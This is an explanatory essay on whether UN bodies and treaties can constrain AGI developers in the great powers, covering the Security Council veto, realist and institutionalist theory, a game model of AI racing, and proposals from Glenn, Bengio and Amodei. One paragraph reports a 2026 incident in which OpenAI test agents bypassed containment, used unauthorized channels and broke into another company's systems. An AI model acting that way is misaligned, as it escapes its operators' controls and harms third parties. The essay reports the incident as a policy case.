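# Can international institutions constrain AGI developers based in the great powers?

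## Who builds advanced AI and what international bodies can order

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A small group of companies is trying to build it, and nearly all of the leading ones are based in the United States or China. Both countries are permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, the only UN body that can give governments binding orders on peace and security, and either can veto such an order. Whether the UN and related treaties and agencies can still constrain these companies depends partly on law, but also on who makes AI chips and what powerful governments have tolerated in the past.

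### AGI and two ways it could go badly wrong

There is no agreed test for when AGI has arrived, and some definitions are stricter than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, uses a stricter definition than the one above. It describes AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". A system that could do most of a programmer's or a lawyer's work but still failed at some odd, simple tasks might meet the definition above but not this one. Superintelligence means AI well beyond the best humans in most fields. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term could have either meaning in official statements. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. In practice,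 any rules would apply to frontier developers, because a regulator can identify them today without first settling what counts as AGI.

Two catastrophic risks lie behind most calls for international control. One is misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with AI, for instance by developing a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is still hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials holds back would-be attackers. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

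Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop them. It can happen without anyone intending harm. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) connects it with misalignment, in which a system's goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They say it requires a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that capability, and has been deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities.

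Other people use the term far more loosely. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date", and the broadest definition already includes a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, grades the danger on warning levels from 0 to 5, which seems more useful than a yes-or-no judgment.

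Misuse and loss of control require different international rules. Governments can address misuse by pursuing the user and by requiring safeguards before a model goes on sale. Loss of control could begin inside the developer's own data centre before any release, so a rule against it has to cover training and internal testing, which companies and their governments are least willing to open to foreigners.

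### Where the frontier developers are

American companies lead in advanced AI. In late 2026, the top public model on the Intelligence Index was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. It scored 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The index is published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores models on a wide range of benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of their Chinese competitors, and puts the Chinese lag at up to nine months.

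American models lead Chinese ones, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey, put Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March. On Arena, a site where users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, American firms held the whole top ten in mid-October. The best Chinese model ranked 16th, 37 points behind the leader's 1,525, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Private AI investment is more uneven, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, excluding state funding (The Next Web, 2026).

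Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so an order to a Chinese developer would have to come before release to have much effect.

The other three permanent members have less at stake. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, by Data Party THU, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 31 from China (The Next Web reports 30), five from South Korea, and one each from France, the United Kingdom and Canada. Russia is not on the list.

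France has moved up since. In October 2026, Large 4, from the French company Mistral, ranked as the best model from outside the United States and China, although it scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index and trailed open models from four Chinese companies (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). On that basis, *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) placed France third in the world. The United Kingdom is home to Google DeepMind, which has an American parent company, and to a government institute that tests advanced models.

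Russia trails in general-purpose models, though the Geneva Graduate Institute calls it a leading military AI power. Russian diplomats argue that the Security Council is the wrong forum for governing military AI. As a permanent member, Russia could veto a resolution there even if the United States and China had drafted it together.

### How an international rule reaches a company

International law is mainly law between states. A treaty puts duties on governments, and these bind a company only when a government turns them into a licence condition, an export ban or a court order. Even when the Security Council names a company in a sanctions resolution, it relies on governments to freeze the company's accounts.

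A frontier developer's home government has the most power over it, because it can search the developer's offices, prosecute its managers and cut off its electricity. Other states can influence the developer only where it sells, buys or hosts something. A state with a large market can set conditions for selling there. A state that makes an essential component can withhold it, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. A state with data centres on its soil can regulate what runs in them, but this gives other states little influence over American developers, because the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

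The US government has already used this kind of leverage over Chinese developers, without a treaty or UN decision. The US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on how data centres rent computing capacity to Chinese customers, some of whom had been renting it elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has allegedly delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

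### What the Security Council can order

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a procedural decision needs any nine votes, while a substantive decision needs nine that include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member can veto a substantive decision by voting against it, but abstaining does not block it. Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, not from decisions on enforcement.

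The Council has broad powers when its members can agree. States that join the UN agree under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so it can bind a government that objects to a particular order. Its strongest orders come under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council first determines, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and then decides what members must do about it. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations and communications, and Article 42 covers military action.

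Article 39 of the UN Charter does not list what counts as a threat to the peace, so the Security Council could treat a dangerous AI training run as one if it had the votes. Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it exempts enforcement under Chapter VII. A government therefore could not defeat a Chapter VII order just by arguing that a company training a model within its borders is a domestic matter.

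An invented case shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose a company in a permanent member's territory starts a training run that the other governments on the Council consider reckless. They draft a resolution under Chapter VII with three parts:

- it determines that the run is a threat to the peace;
- it orders the home state to halt the run;
- it orders every UN member to stop supplying the company with chips until the run has stopped.

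If the developer's home state is a permanent member of the UN Security Council, it can veto a resolution even when the other fourteen members vote in favour, five more than the required nine. The ban on chip sales would then fail along with the order to halt, so the resolution would not bind other governments either.

If the training run took place in a state without a permanent seat on the Security Council, the resolution would pass by the same vote of 14 to 1 and bind that state, provided that the one vote against came from an elected member. A permanent member could still veto the resolution to protect anyone it chose, in any country, including one of its own companies that rented a data centre abroad.

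Even if the resolution passes, the company's order to stop would come from its host government, not the UN, because under Article 48 member states carry out Council decisions. The host government would issue the order under its own law, and the order would be as effective as that government chose to make it.

### What the General Assembly and treaties can do

After the failed vote, the same governments could turn to the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote and nobody has a veto. The Assembly could call for a halt by a two-thirds majority, but on matters of this kind it can only recommend. The Charter requires it to refer any question on which "action is necessary" to the Security Council. Even if all 192 other members voted for a halt, the company's home state would have no legal duty to comply.

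The Assembly does have powers over the UN itself. It approves the budget and can set up new bodies, such as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which it created in 2025. It can therefore pay people to study AI developers, but these powers don't let it stop the developers.

The remaining route is a treaty. A treaty can go further than the Council ever has on AI, with permanent inspectors and detailed technical limits, and no veto can block states from writing one. But it binds only the states that consent to it. In the invented case, the home state could stay out even if every other government ratified a ban on dangerous training runs. The parties could then close their markets to its companies or refuse to sell them chips. Whether this pressure worked would depend on what the parties were able to withhold.

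### Four degrees of constraint

Constraining a developer means changing what it does. People who argue about whether international bodies can do this often mean different things, so it helps to separate four degrees of constraint: discussing, setting rules, checking and compelling.

Discussing means that governments, and sometimes companies, exchange information and warnings without taking on any duties. Setting rules means that a body states what developers or governments should do, in binding or non-binding form. A rule might require a government licence for any training run above a compute threshold, which is a set number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. Checking means that someone other than the developer finds out whether it follows the rule, for example by inspecting data centres or measuring their electricity use. Checking between parties to an agreement is usually called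 verification. Compelling means making a developer comply when it or its home government is unwilling, for example by cutting off its supply of chips.

Each degree of constraint is harder to reach than the one before, and reaching one does not guarantee the next. For example, states have signed treaties that don't provide for inspectors. Talks can also change behaviour when a government learns something new from them, but warnings alone don't oblige a developer to stop.

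### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, models at the American developer OpenAI bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had communicated through unauthorized channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, contrary to the goals of their assigned tasks. The company had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents acted against their operators' wishes on another company's computers, but this was not loss of control in the severe sense of Bengio and colleagues, because the agents did not stay beyond their operators' reach. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood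 Research, published a 91-page review at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI had limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). No international body had the power to require more than this voluntary review. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the Security Council to establish international safety standards, and the United States told the Council that it opposed a global regulator, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

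There are roughly four views on using international institutions to constrain AI developers. The first is that great powers cannot be bound, because a state that can veto an order or leave a treaty will obey only while it suits them to. The second is that governments can build the UN up to do the job, and Secretary-General António Guterres has long pushed for global governance of AI. The third is that the United States and China must agree first, with everyone else joining later. The fourth is that international bodies should not constrain AI developers at all. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported.

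These views part on five questions:

- Does the law offer a way round the veto?
- Have great powers kept earlier limits on dangerous technology, including limits on themselves?
- Is the UN gaining or losing the capacity to act?
- What leverage do other states have over American and Chinese companies?
- What can restrain the developers from inside their own countries?

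## The view that great powers cannot be bound

Realism is one of the main schools of international relations, and its adherents are not surprised by the veto in the UN Security Council. The victors of the Second World War designed the Council so that it could never give orders to any of them. Realists accept that great powers sign treaties and sometimes keep them for decades, but they deny that a treaty can make a great power give up something it considers vital. On this view, the United States and China will restrain their AI developers if each government decides that restraint serves its interests, and an international rule will have little effect on that decision.

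### The realist case

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, started from five assumptions:

- No authority stands above states. Realists call this anarchy, by which they don't mean chaos.
- Every state has some ability to attack others.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may also change.
- A state's most basic aim is to survive.
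- States think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate.

None of these alone makes a state aggressive, but Mearsheimer argues that together they give every state reason to fear the others. A threatened government has nobody to call for help, so it relies on its own strength and tries to become stronger than its rivals.

States still cooperate in this world, and Mearsheimer mentions the arms control agreements of the Cold War. But he thinks cooperation is limited because states worry that their rivals will cheat and because they worry about relative gains, meaning how much they get from a deal compared with their rivals. A deal that makes both states richer can still look bad to the one that gains less, because its rival may turn the difference into military power.

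Mearsheimer defines international institutions as sets of rules for how states should cooperate and compete. In his view, they don't remove either worry, and the strongest states write the rules to keep or increase their own power. He grants that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he credits the balance between American and Soviet power, which the United States used NATO to manage.

Kenneth Waltz, another leading realist, described international politics as a self-help system. In 2000, he argued that nuclear weapons had changed how some states protect themselves but had not changed that system. A realist could say the same of AGI, because however capable it was, it would not create anyone who could enforce a promise between Washington and Beijing. The exception would be an AI that let one state dominate all the others, which is the outcome its rivals would most want to prevent.

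Allison (2016) made a similar claim about courts in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict*, arguing that no permanent member of the UN Security Council had ever accepted a ruling that it believed infringed its sovereignty or national security. A reply in the Philippine news outlet Rappler objected that great powers had sometimes rejected a ruling but later complied. Allison's claim is also difficult to disprove, because he could say that any government that complied had not considered the matter vital.

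### Why AI may be a harder case

These arguments are older than the AI race, but several features of AI make them stronger. The most important is the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist the state that held it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing must assume that AGI would bring such an advantage, because otherwise coming second would be much less frightening. They must also assume that a rival is racing or soon will be, because otherwise there is no hurry. Some people in the industry hold both beliefs. The venture capital firm a16z has called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI".

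How quickly cheating does harm also matters. A state cheated on a trade agreement loses some income and can retaliate later. In military affairs, Mearsheimer warns of "swift, decisive defection", a phrase he takes from the political scientist Charles Lipson. Chinese AI developers may be less than a year behind American ones, so a Chinese developer that secretly kept training during a one-year halt could put China ahead.

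Military AI is also hard to separate from other AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or an army exploit them. A treaty that covered only military systems would therefore leave much of the danger in place, while a treaty on all advanced models would restrict a large commercial industry. Mearsheimer would expect governments to resist the wider treaty even if they had no military plans for AI, because he thinks military strength depends heavily on economic strength.

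A halt that applied equally to the United States and China would affect them differently, depending on when it began. If both stopped training larger models tomorrow, China would accept second place and the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead. If the halt began only after Chinese developers had caught up, the United States would lose its current lead. Both governments could therefore want a halt but reject each other's proposed start date.

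### The race as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, makes the problem easier to see. Suppose two states each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much each state values each outcome.

| State A | State B | Without shared danger (A, B) | With shared danger (A, B) |
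|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Restrains | 4, 1 | 2.5, −0.5 |
| Restrains | Races | 1, 4 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| Races | Races | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Without shared danger, State A does better by racing, whatever State B does. If B holds back, racing raises A's payoff from 3 to 4, and if B races, it raises A's payoff from 1 to 2. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking it.

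Suppose that a race could end in loss of control and hurt both states, whichever one caused it. The last column subtracts an expected loss of 1.5 (the harm multiplied by its probability) from each state whenever at least one of them races. If B restrains, A now gets 3 by restraining and 2.5 by racing, so A no longer gains by cheating. If B races, A gets 0.5 by racing and −0.5 by restraining, so A races too. The game is now a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable and each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

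Apart from the danger, a state that restrains itself loses 1 point whatever its rival does. If the rival restrains itself too, the state avoids an expected loss of 1.5 points. Restraint is therefore worthwhile when 1.5 times the probability that the rival restrains itself is more than 1, so the probability must be above two-thirds. If the expected loss were 3, a probability above one-third would be enough. If it were below 1, restraint would not be worthwhile even if the state trusted its rival completely.

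Each number depends on an assumption that a government might reject:

- The 4 for racing alone assumes that there is a prize for getting to AGI first.
- The 1 for restraining alone assumes that falling behind a racing rival is worse than racing alongside it.
- The 3 for mutual restraint assumes that neither state is so confident of winning that it would rather race.
- The loss of 1.5 assumes that both governments believe in the danger, and that one racing state is as dangerous as two.

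The last of these matters most. A government that put the expected loss at 0.5 would get 3.5 by racing alone, so it would still cheat. But if two racing states were much more dangerous than one, a state could make itself safer by stopping first. If the loss were 1.5 with one racer and more than 2.5 with two, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They say states have a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that the risks of war and loss of control are highest in that case. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not. The implied 80% trust in China would be enough to justify American restraint in the game above. But the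 20% is an assumption, and the example treats Chinese dominance as no worse than loss of control. An American official who thought loss of control unlikely could accept the method and still want to race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states that can race or pause, to find when self-interest alone would make them pause. One outcome in the model is a "safe loss", in which the rival wins and the losing state remains safe. Realists would doubt that a loss could be safe if the winner had a decisive advantage, because the loser would then depend on the winner's good intentions.

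The game also assumes that each state cares only about its own score, an objection Mearsheimer makes to his opponents' use of the prisoner's dilemma. A state that cared only about its lead would ignore the shared danger, since a loss that hits both states equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. Even a mild concern for the lead could restart the race. With shared danger, racing alone leaves a state half a point worse off than mutual restraint but puts it 3 points ahead of its rival. It would race if it valued each point of lead at more than a sixth of a point of its own score.

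This argument has a limit, however, because realists assume that survival is a state's most basic aim. A government that seriously expected AI to destroy it should therefore be willing to give up some of its lead.

### Why strong states write rules

Institutionalists agree with realists that states are self-interested and that no world government can enforce their promises, but they draw a more hopeful conclusion. *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) argues that governments create international rules because rules make it easier to reach and keep deals they already want.

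To illustrate the economist Ronald Coase's theorem about bargaining, Keohane imagines a paint factory whose soot dirties a laundry's washing. It would cost the factory $10,000 to stop the soot and the laundry $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even without a court, the laundry could pay the factory $15,000 to stop, and both would be better off. Governments often miss bargains like this because they know too little about each other, negotiation is expensive and nobody enforces the result. A standing organization gives them somewhere to negotiate. Its rules mean they don't have to start again with each new question, and its reports help them see who is keeping the deal. Keohane considers information the most important of these benefits.

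In the game with shared danger, a body that reported reliably on both countries' data centres could raise each state's confidence in the other above two-thirds, even without any power to punish. It would also make misplaced trust less harmful, because a state that learned early of cheating could resume its own training.

Rules can also turn one decision into a series. Suppose the states repeatedly play the game without shared danger, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If the chance of another round is always above one half, cheating leaves the state worse off on average.

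Keohane thinks institutions can help states know what to expect of one another, but he does not expect them to give states orders. He compares them to informal understandings between large companies, which help each company predict what the others will do even though no court enforces them. He also thinks institutions are easier to maintain than to create. If he is right, an AI agreement that governments reached during a brief period of alarm might outlast the alarm.

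American history offers some evidence that strong states want institutions. The political scientist John Ruggie pointed out that after 1945 American policymakers pursued the national interest but also had aims for the UN, NATO and European unification, despite opposition from realists at home.

### Where vital interests begin

Realists answer that rules of this kind work until something vital is at stake. Keohane's book is about the world economy, where a government that loses one dispute can expect another. If the first state to build AGI gained a decisive advantage, there might be no later dispute, and a threat to retaliate in future would deter nobody. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so it bases its case for restraint on the danger of the race itself.

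*The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) argues, against the realists, that institutions can matter in security. Realists say that governments must assume the worst because they can't be sure what their rivals intend. The paper replies that this uncertainty should make reliable information especially valuable. It also argues that relative gains matter less when a deal offers large benefits or involves more than two states. But it accepts that institutions would not matter in a world of only two states whose interests conflicted completely.

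The AI race is close to that exception because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. But their interests do not conflict completely if both would suffer from loss of control. How much their interests overlap depends on how likely loss of control is. Neither theory can be used to estimate that likelihood, because it depends on the AI systems themselves.

### What would prove either side wrong

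Realists and institutionalists can both explain away awkward cases. If a great power keeps a costly agreement, realists can say the agreement must have served its interests. If an institution fails, institutionalists can say they never expected every institution to succeed. Keohane and Martin said this about the International Energy Agency, after Keohane had called its response to the 1979 oil crisis a fiasco.

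Mearsheimer asked his opponents for cases in which states would have been too afraid of cheating to cooperate without an institution. Keohane and Martin cited Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea, which found that new rules on ships' tanks had sharply affected deliberate discharges. This is good evidence that a rule's design can change behaviour, but no great power's survival was at stake.

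They also suggested looking at periods when power shifted quickly and institutions changed little. The end of the Cold War was one such period. Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that NATO might fall apart without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken. By 1995 both were expanding. He was wrong about these institutions, but their growth did not show that a rule could make the United States give up something vital.

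The evidence against realism would be stronger if a great power kept to an agreed limit while losing ground to a rival, even though it could have withdrawn without punishment. Institutionalists would have to concede the argument if great powers dropped their agreements whenever the balance of power shifted, or if inspected states cheated as often as uninspected ones.

Realists would find it hardest to explain an American government that, while ahead in AI, let foreign inspectors check its companies' training runs and then stopped a run that broke an agreed limit. Institutionalists would find it hardest to explain both governments racing even though they believed the race endangered them and had a reliable way to check each other. Neither has happened, so the closest evidence comes from agreements on nuclear and other weapons.

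## The view that the UN can be built up to do it

People who want a UN-centred system mostly accept that the UN cannot restrain an American or Chinese developer today, but they focus on what it could become. When realists point to the veto, supporters cite treaties that began as little more than a statement of aims and later acquired real duties.

Secretary-General António Guterres is the most prominent of them. In September 2026 he called runaway AI one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A year earlier he had called for a binding treaty against lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, as CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reported.

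Others in this camp differ on how large a role the UN should have. The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that reported to the UN in 2024, proposed only "a light, agile structure". The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, wants a treaty on AGI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wants frontier developers to need a licence. In September 2025, the signatories of a public call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines", meaning things that nobody may build AI to do or use it for. AI developers were among the signatories, according to Semafor's *UN Security Council meets to discuss AI risks* (2025).

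### Why the UN

The first reason is legitimacy. A few companies in a few countries are making decisions that could affect everyone, and most people have no say in them. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* argued that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all".

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) tried to measure how many governments lack a say in AI governance by checking which had joined seven international efforts. These included the OECD and G20 principles, a G7 statement, and the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group.

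The figure of 118 is correct, but it depends on what the Advisory Body chose to count. The Body left out regional efforts and the UN's own (a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions). Most countries could never have joined the G7 or the G20 anyway. China is not one of the 118 because it belongs to the G20. The count shows that many governments have no voice, which is a real complaint, but the governments that host the frontier developers already have one.

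Universal membership is also supposed to make rules work better. If only some countries required a licence for large training runs, a company could build its next data centre in one that didn't. The Advisory Body argues that rules must cover the whole world to prevent this kind of race to the bottom and to deal with incidents that cross borders. This argument is fairly weak at the moment, because two governments could between them regulate nearly all the frontier developers. It will get stronger if the ability to train dangerous models spreads.

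The last argument is that binding rules grow from weak beginnings. A government that would never admit inspectors may still agree to a meeting and an annual report. Once there are officials, a budget and shared data, the next step is easier to take. *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a Club of Rome article by Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, adds that fear can speed this up. During the Cold War many people thought nuclear war was inevitable, and their shared fear helped produce agreements to manage the arms race. But the two superpowers negotiated several of the most important agreements with each other, so the example supports a deal between Washington and Beijing at least as well as it supports the UN.

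### Four proposals and who could stop them

The most ambitious plan comes from an expert panel that Glenn chaired for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents that has no power over governments. Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations* lists Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese scholar Lan Xue among the panel's nine members. The panel reported in May 2025 and asked for a special session of the General Assembly on four proposals. Glenn presented the proposals to the former presidents again a year later in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026).

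**A global AGI observatory** would track progress towards AGI and warn governments about dangers. The General Assembly could create it by a vote, and the United States could not prevent this. But without a right to enter developers' facilities, the observatory would have to rely on what developers and their governments chose to share, and the United States could ensure that it received little.

The observatory's experts might also disagree about what to look for. Glenn quotes Bengio's complaint that the UN's existing scientific panel has no working group on AGI and that some members resist discussing loss of control. That resistance did not stop the panel from publishing a brief in September on how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments. An observatory could reach the first degree of constraint, discussing. It would better inform the discussion, and governments could later use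 its work to decide what to check.

**An international certification system** would identify the best safety practices and certify AI systems that followed them. Glenn's panel wanted it to verify that a system is under control, does not deceive people and is aligned with human values. Researchers don't yet know how to establish these things. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI says that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control it or predict how it will develop. Three families of standards bodies had published 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, without agreed definitions of "safety" or "transparency". In response, the Advisory Body proposed only a standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and look for gaps.

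A developer could choose not to apply for a certificate, and its government could forbid it to show a model to foreign examiners. A certification body could therefore set rules for all developers but check only those that volunteered. Certification would have more force if importing countries refused to buy uncertified systems.

**A UN framework convention on AGI** would be a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, which are separate treaties attached to it. Any state could stay out, or join the convention and refuse a protocol. At first the convention would provide a place for discussion and some general rules. A protocol could later let the states that accepted it check each other's compliance.

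**A UN agency for AGI** could constrain developers more than the other proposals, but its supporters are the most tentative. Glenn's panel asked only for a feasibility study, because it considered AGI much harder to manage than nuclear technology. The Advisory Body also left an agency as an open question. The General Assembly could order a study now, but an agency with inspectors would need a treaty and could inspect only in countries that had agreed to inspections.

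The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the world may need something similar for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are the five permanent members of the Security Council. The treaty's inspection duties fall on everyone else. An AGI agency that copied this arrangement would exempt the United States and China, where nearly all the frontier developers are. To be useful, it would have to start with those two countries. If they agreed, it could get as far as checking compliance.

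### How a framework convention turns into duties

Climate change is the best-known example of the framework method, and the Advisory Body had it in mind. It named the climate panel as a precedent for a UN panel on AI, and it wanted that panel to inform a policy dialogue in the way climate scientists inform the annual climate conferences. The climate regime developed in six steps:

1. *Agreeing on the facts.* Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990.
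2. *Agreeing on an aim.* In the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. They accepted no binding cuts in emissions, and nearly every state joined, including the United States and China.
3. *Reporting and meeting.* The convention required its parties to report their emissions and created an annual conference, so the subject stayed on the agenda even when governments had lost interest.
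4. *Admitting that the aim is not enough.* The first conference, in 1995, concluded that the existing promises were inadequate and opened talks on binding ones.
5. *Adding duties.* The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialized countries binding targets. Together they were to cut emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012.
6. *Adding consequences.* Under Kyoto's compliance rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30%.

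An AGI convention could develop in the same way. Governments might first promise that nobody will train a system that its operators cannot reliably stop. They would then report every training run above a compute threshold to an annual conference. By the time they negotiated a limit on such runs, they would already agree on how to count them and know roughly how many there were. A protocol could then set the limit and establish inspections. This is much easier to imagine than a treaty that requires inspections from the start.

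The climate regime ran into trouble when its obligations became expensive. In July 1997, before the Kyoto talks finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any protocol that left developing countries without targets or seriously harmed the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. China ratified it but had no target, because it counted as a developing country. So when Kyoto entered into force in 2005, neither of the world's two largest emitters had a binding limit under it.

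The consequences of missing a target under the Kyoto Protocol were also weak. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin when it announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing. The Paris Agreement of 2015 brought nearly every country back by asking for less. Each country must set its own target and report on it, but is not legally required to meet it. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change too.

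I think this record supports about half the claim about weak beginnings. A vague treaty grew into a lasting institution with nearly universal membership and good data, but it did not lead to binding limits on the two countries that mattered most, which also matter most for AGI. The same method worked better for the ozone layer, where the parties to the original treaty added the much stricter Montreal Protocol two years later.

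Regulators would have far fewer actors to monitor for AI than for climate change, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas almost everyone emits carbon dioxide. But they may have far less time to set up the institutions. Kyoto entered into force seventeen years after the IPCC was founded, and the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, observes that many of the UN's procedures date from "an era of telegrams". Glenn thinks that AI able to rewrite and improve its own code could arrive in two to five years, and he wants the new institutions in place within three.

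### What Amodei and Bengio asked of the Security Council

In September 2026 Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, each told the Security Council what they wanted from governments. Amodei began with what he thought every country could accept. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, then ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's promises. He also asked for common tests and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said both misuse and loss of control were too serious to leave to economic and technology ministries alone.

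Bengio went further and wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and later that it is safe to deploy. Frontier AI would need a licence, as medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants do, and developers would have to carry liability insurance.

| Request | Made by | What it would require | Highest degree it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-made biological weapons | Amodei | National laws against it, and safeguards in models | Setting rules |
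| Verification between states | Amodei | Access to models or data centres in other countries | Checking |
| Common tests for misuse and loss of control | Amodei | Agreed methods and pass marks | Setting rules, or checking if outsiders run the tests |
| Notice of serious incidents | Both | A shared definition of an incident and a duty to report it | Setting rules |
| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio | A regulator that can refuse permission | Compelling, but only by the government that issues the licence |
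| Liability insurance | Bengio | A national law, and insurers willing to offer cover | Setting rules |

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any means, so a new ban on AI-made ones would add something only if it specified what governments should demand of AI developers, for instance how to test a model before its release. The ban looks like the easiest item to agree on, because no government wants to defend terrorists, but governments would be less comfortable discussing these demands, particularly for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. The ban would also do nothing about loss of control.

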